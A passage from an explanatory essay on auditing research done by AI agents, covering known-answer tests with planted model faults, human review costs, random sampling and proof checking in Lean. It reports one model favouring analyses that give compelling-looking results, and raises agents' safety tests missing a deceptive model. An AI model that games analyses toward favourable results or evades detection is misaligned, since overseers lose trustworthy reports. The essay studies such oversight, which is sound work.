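Safety research by AI agents poses a further problem for auditors. Suppose an agent designs a test for deceptive behaviour, runs it on a new model and reports that the model passed. An auditor can use the methods described above to check that the agent ran the test, reported the right numbers and did not discard less favourable versions. It is much harder to find out whether the test would have detected a deceptive model.

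A known-answer test can help with this. Researchers could train a fault into a model, hide it from the agent and see whether the agent's test finds it. Luo and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they planted flaws in research projects and asked a language model to find them. As with the 2004 robot, researchers would get an error rate, but only for faults that people already know how to create. If the agent and the model under test came from the same company, they might also share a weakness that the agent would overlook.

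The error rates in this section may also not apply to safety research. Gunsilius, Miao, Luo and their colleagues tested agents on economic and social data, health surveys and artificial puzzles, where researchers knew the right answer or could at least agree on what a reasonable analysis looked like. Musslick and colleagues point out that some scientific goals are hard to turn into a well-defined objective. "Safe enough to use" is one such goal, because people have to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept before anyone can test for it.

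### The cost of human checking

All these measures need people at some point, and agents produce work much faster than people can check it. An analysis in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, one agent running continuously would produce 96 analyses a day, while an expert who spent an hour on each could check eight.

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that they would need months to review what their agents had produced in weeks. They think this creates more than a backlog, because scientific publishing assumes that authors have checked their own work before reviewers see it. If authors can't keep up with their agents, that first check doesn't happen, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that additional reviews can't replace it.

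Human checking can also be unreliable, despite its cost. The experts who reviewed analyses for Miao and colleagues often disagreed about whether an analysis had a major error. Their agreement scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Checking a random sample would make better use of people's time. If reviewers pick 60 results at random from a large collection and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce at least one error in about 95% of such samples. The sample must be random because agents' most polished results may also be their most reliable. The estimate covers only errors that the reviewers can recognise.

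### How far the old safeguards carry over

A reasonable reply is that people don't have to audit open-ended research as a whole. They can let an agent explore freely, then turn each claim they want to rely on into a narrow question with a fixed test, much like Adam's. Other machines can do most of the repetition and checking.

The 2026 results strongly support this reply. Agents' analyses had normal false-positive rates on new data, so this established safeguard worked for AI agents too. Even without new data, restarting agents can correct much of the distortion. Some agents also behave well on narrower tasks. When Gunsilius and colleagues supplied data from a well-known minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked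 good.

Mathematics provides the strongest support. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had proved a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely connected to the prime numbers. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. An auditor doesn't need to know about the failed ideas, because they don't affect whether the proof is valid. Lean checked the proof, and someone later proved the same bounds by a different method.

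Lean can also work quickly. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the agents took 88 hours to find the argument, and formalising and checking it took another 17. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked means the same as the claim in the announcement, but this is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean. Zitnik and colleagues contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. They suggest that scientists should choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would preserve one of Adam's best features, but it wouldn't make the experiments faster.

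Narrowing the question is also not enough to make agents agree. Miao and colleagues repeated their study with every agent estimating the same precisely defined quantity. Agents with opposite beliefs still reached different answers, because they could choose which data to include and what to adjust for. A test has to fix those choices as well.

Finally, research on a narrow question can still go seriously wrong, as the cases of BCY1 and A-Lab's disordered crystals show. Fixing the question in advance prevents an agent from changing it to suit the results, but someone who knows the subject still has to ask what else could have produced those results.
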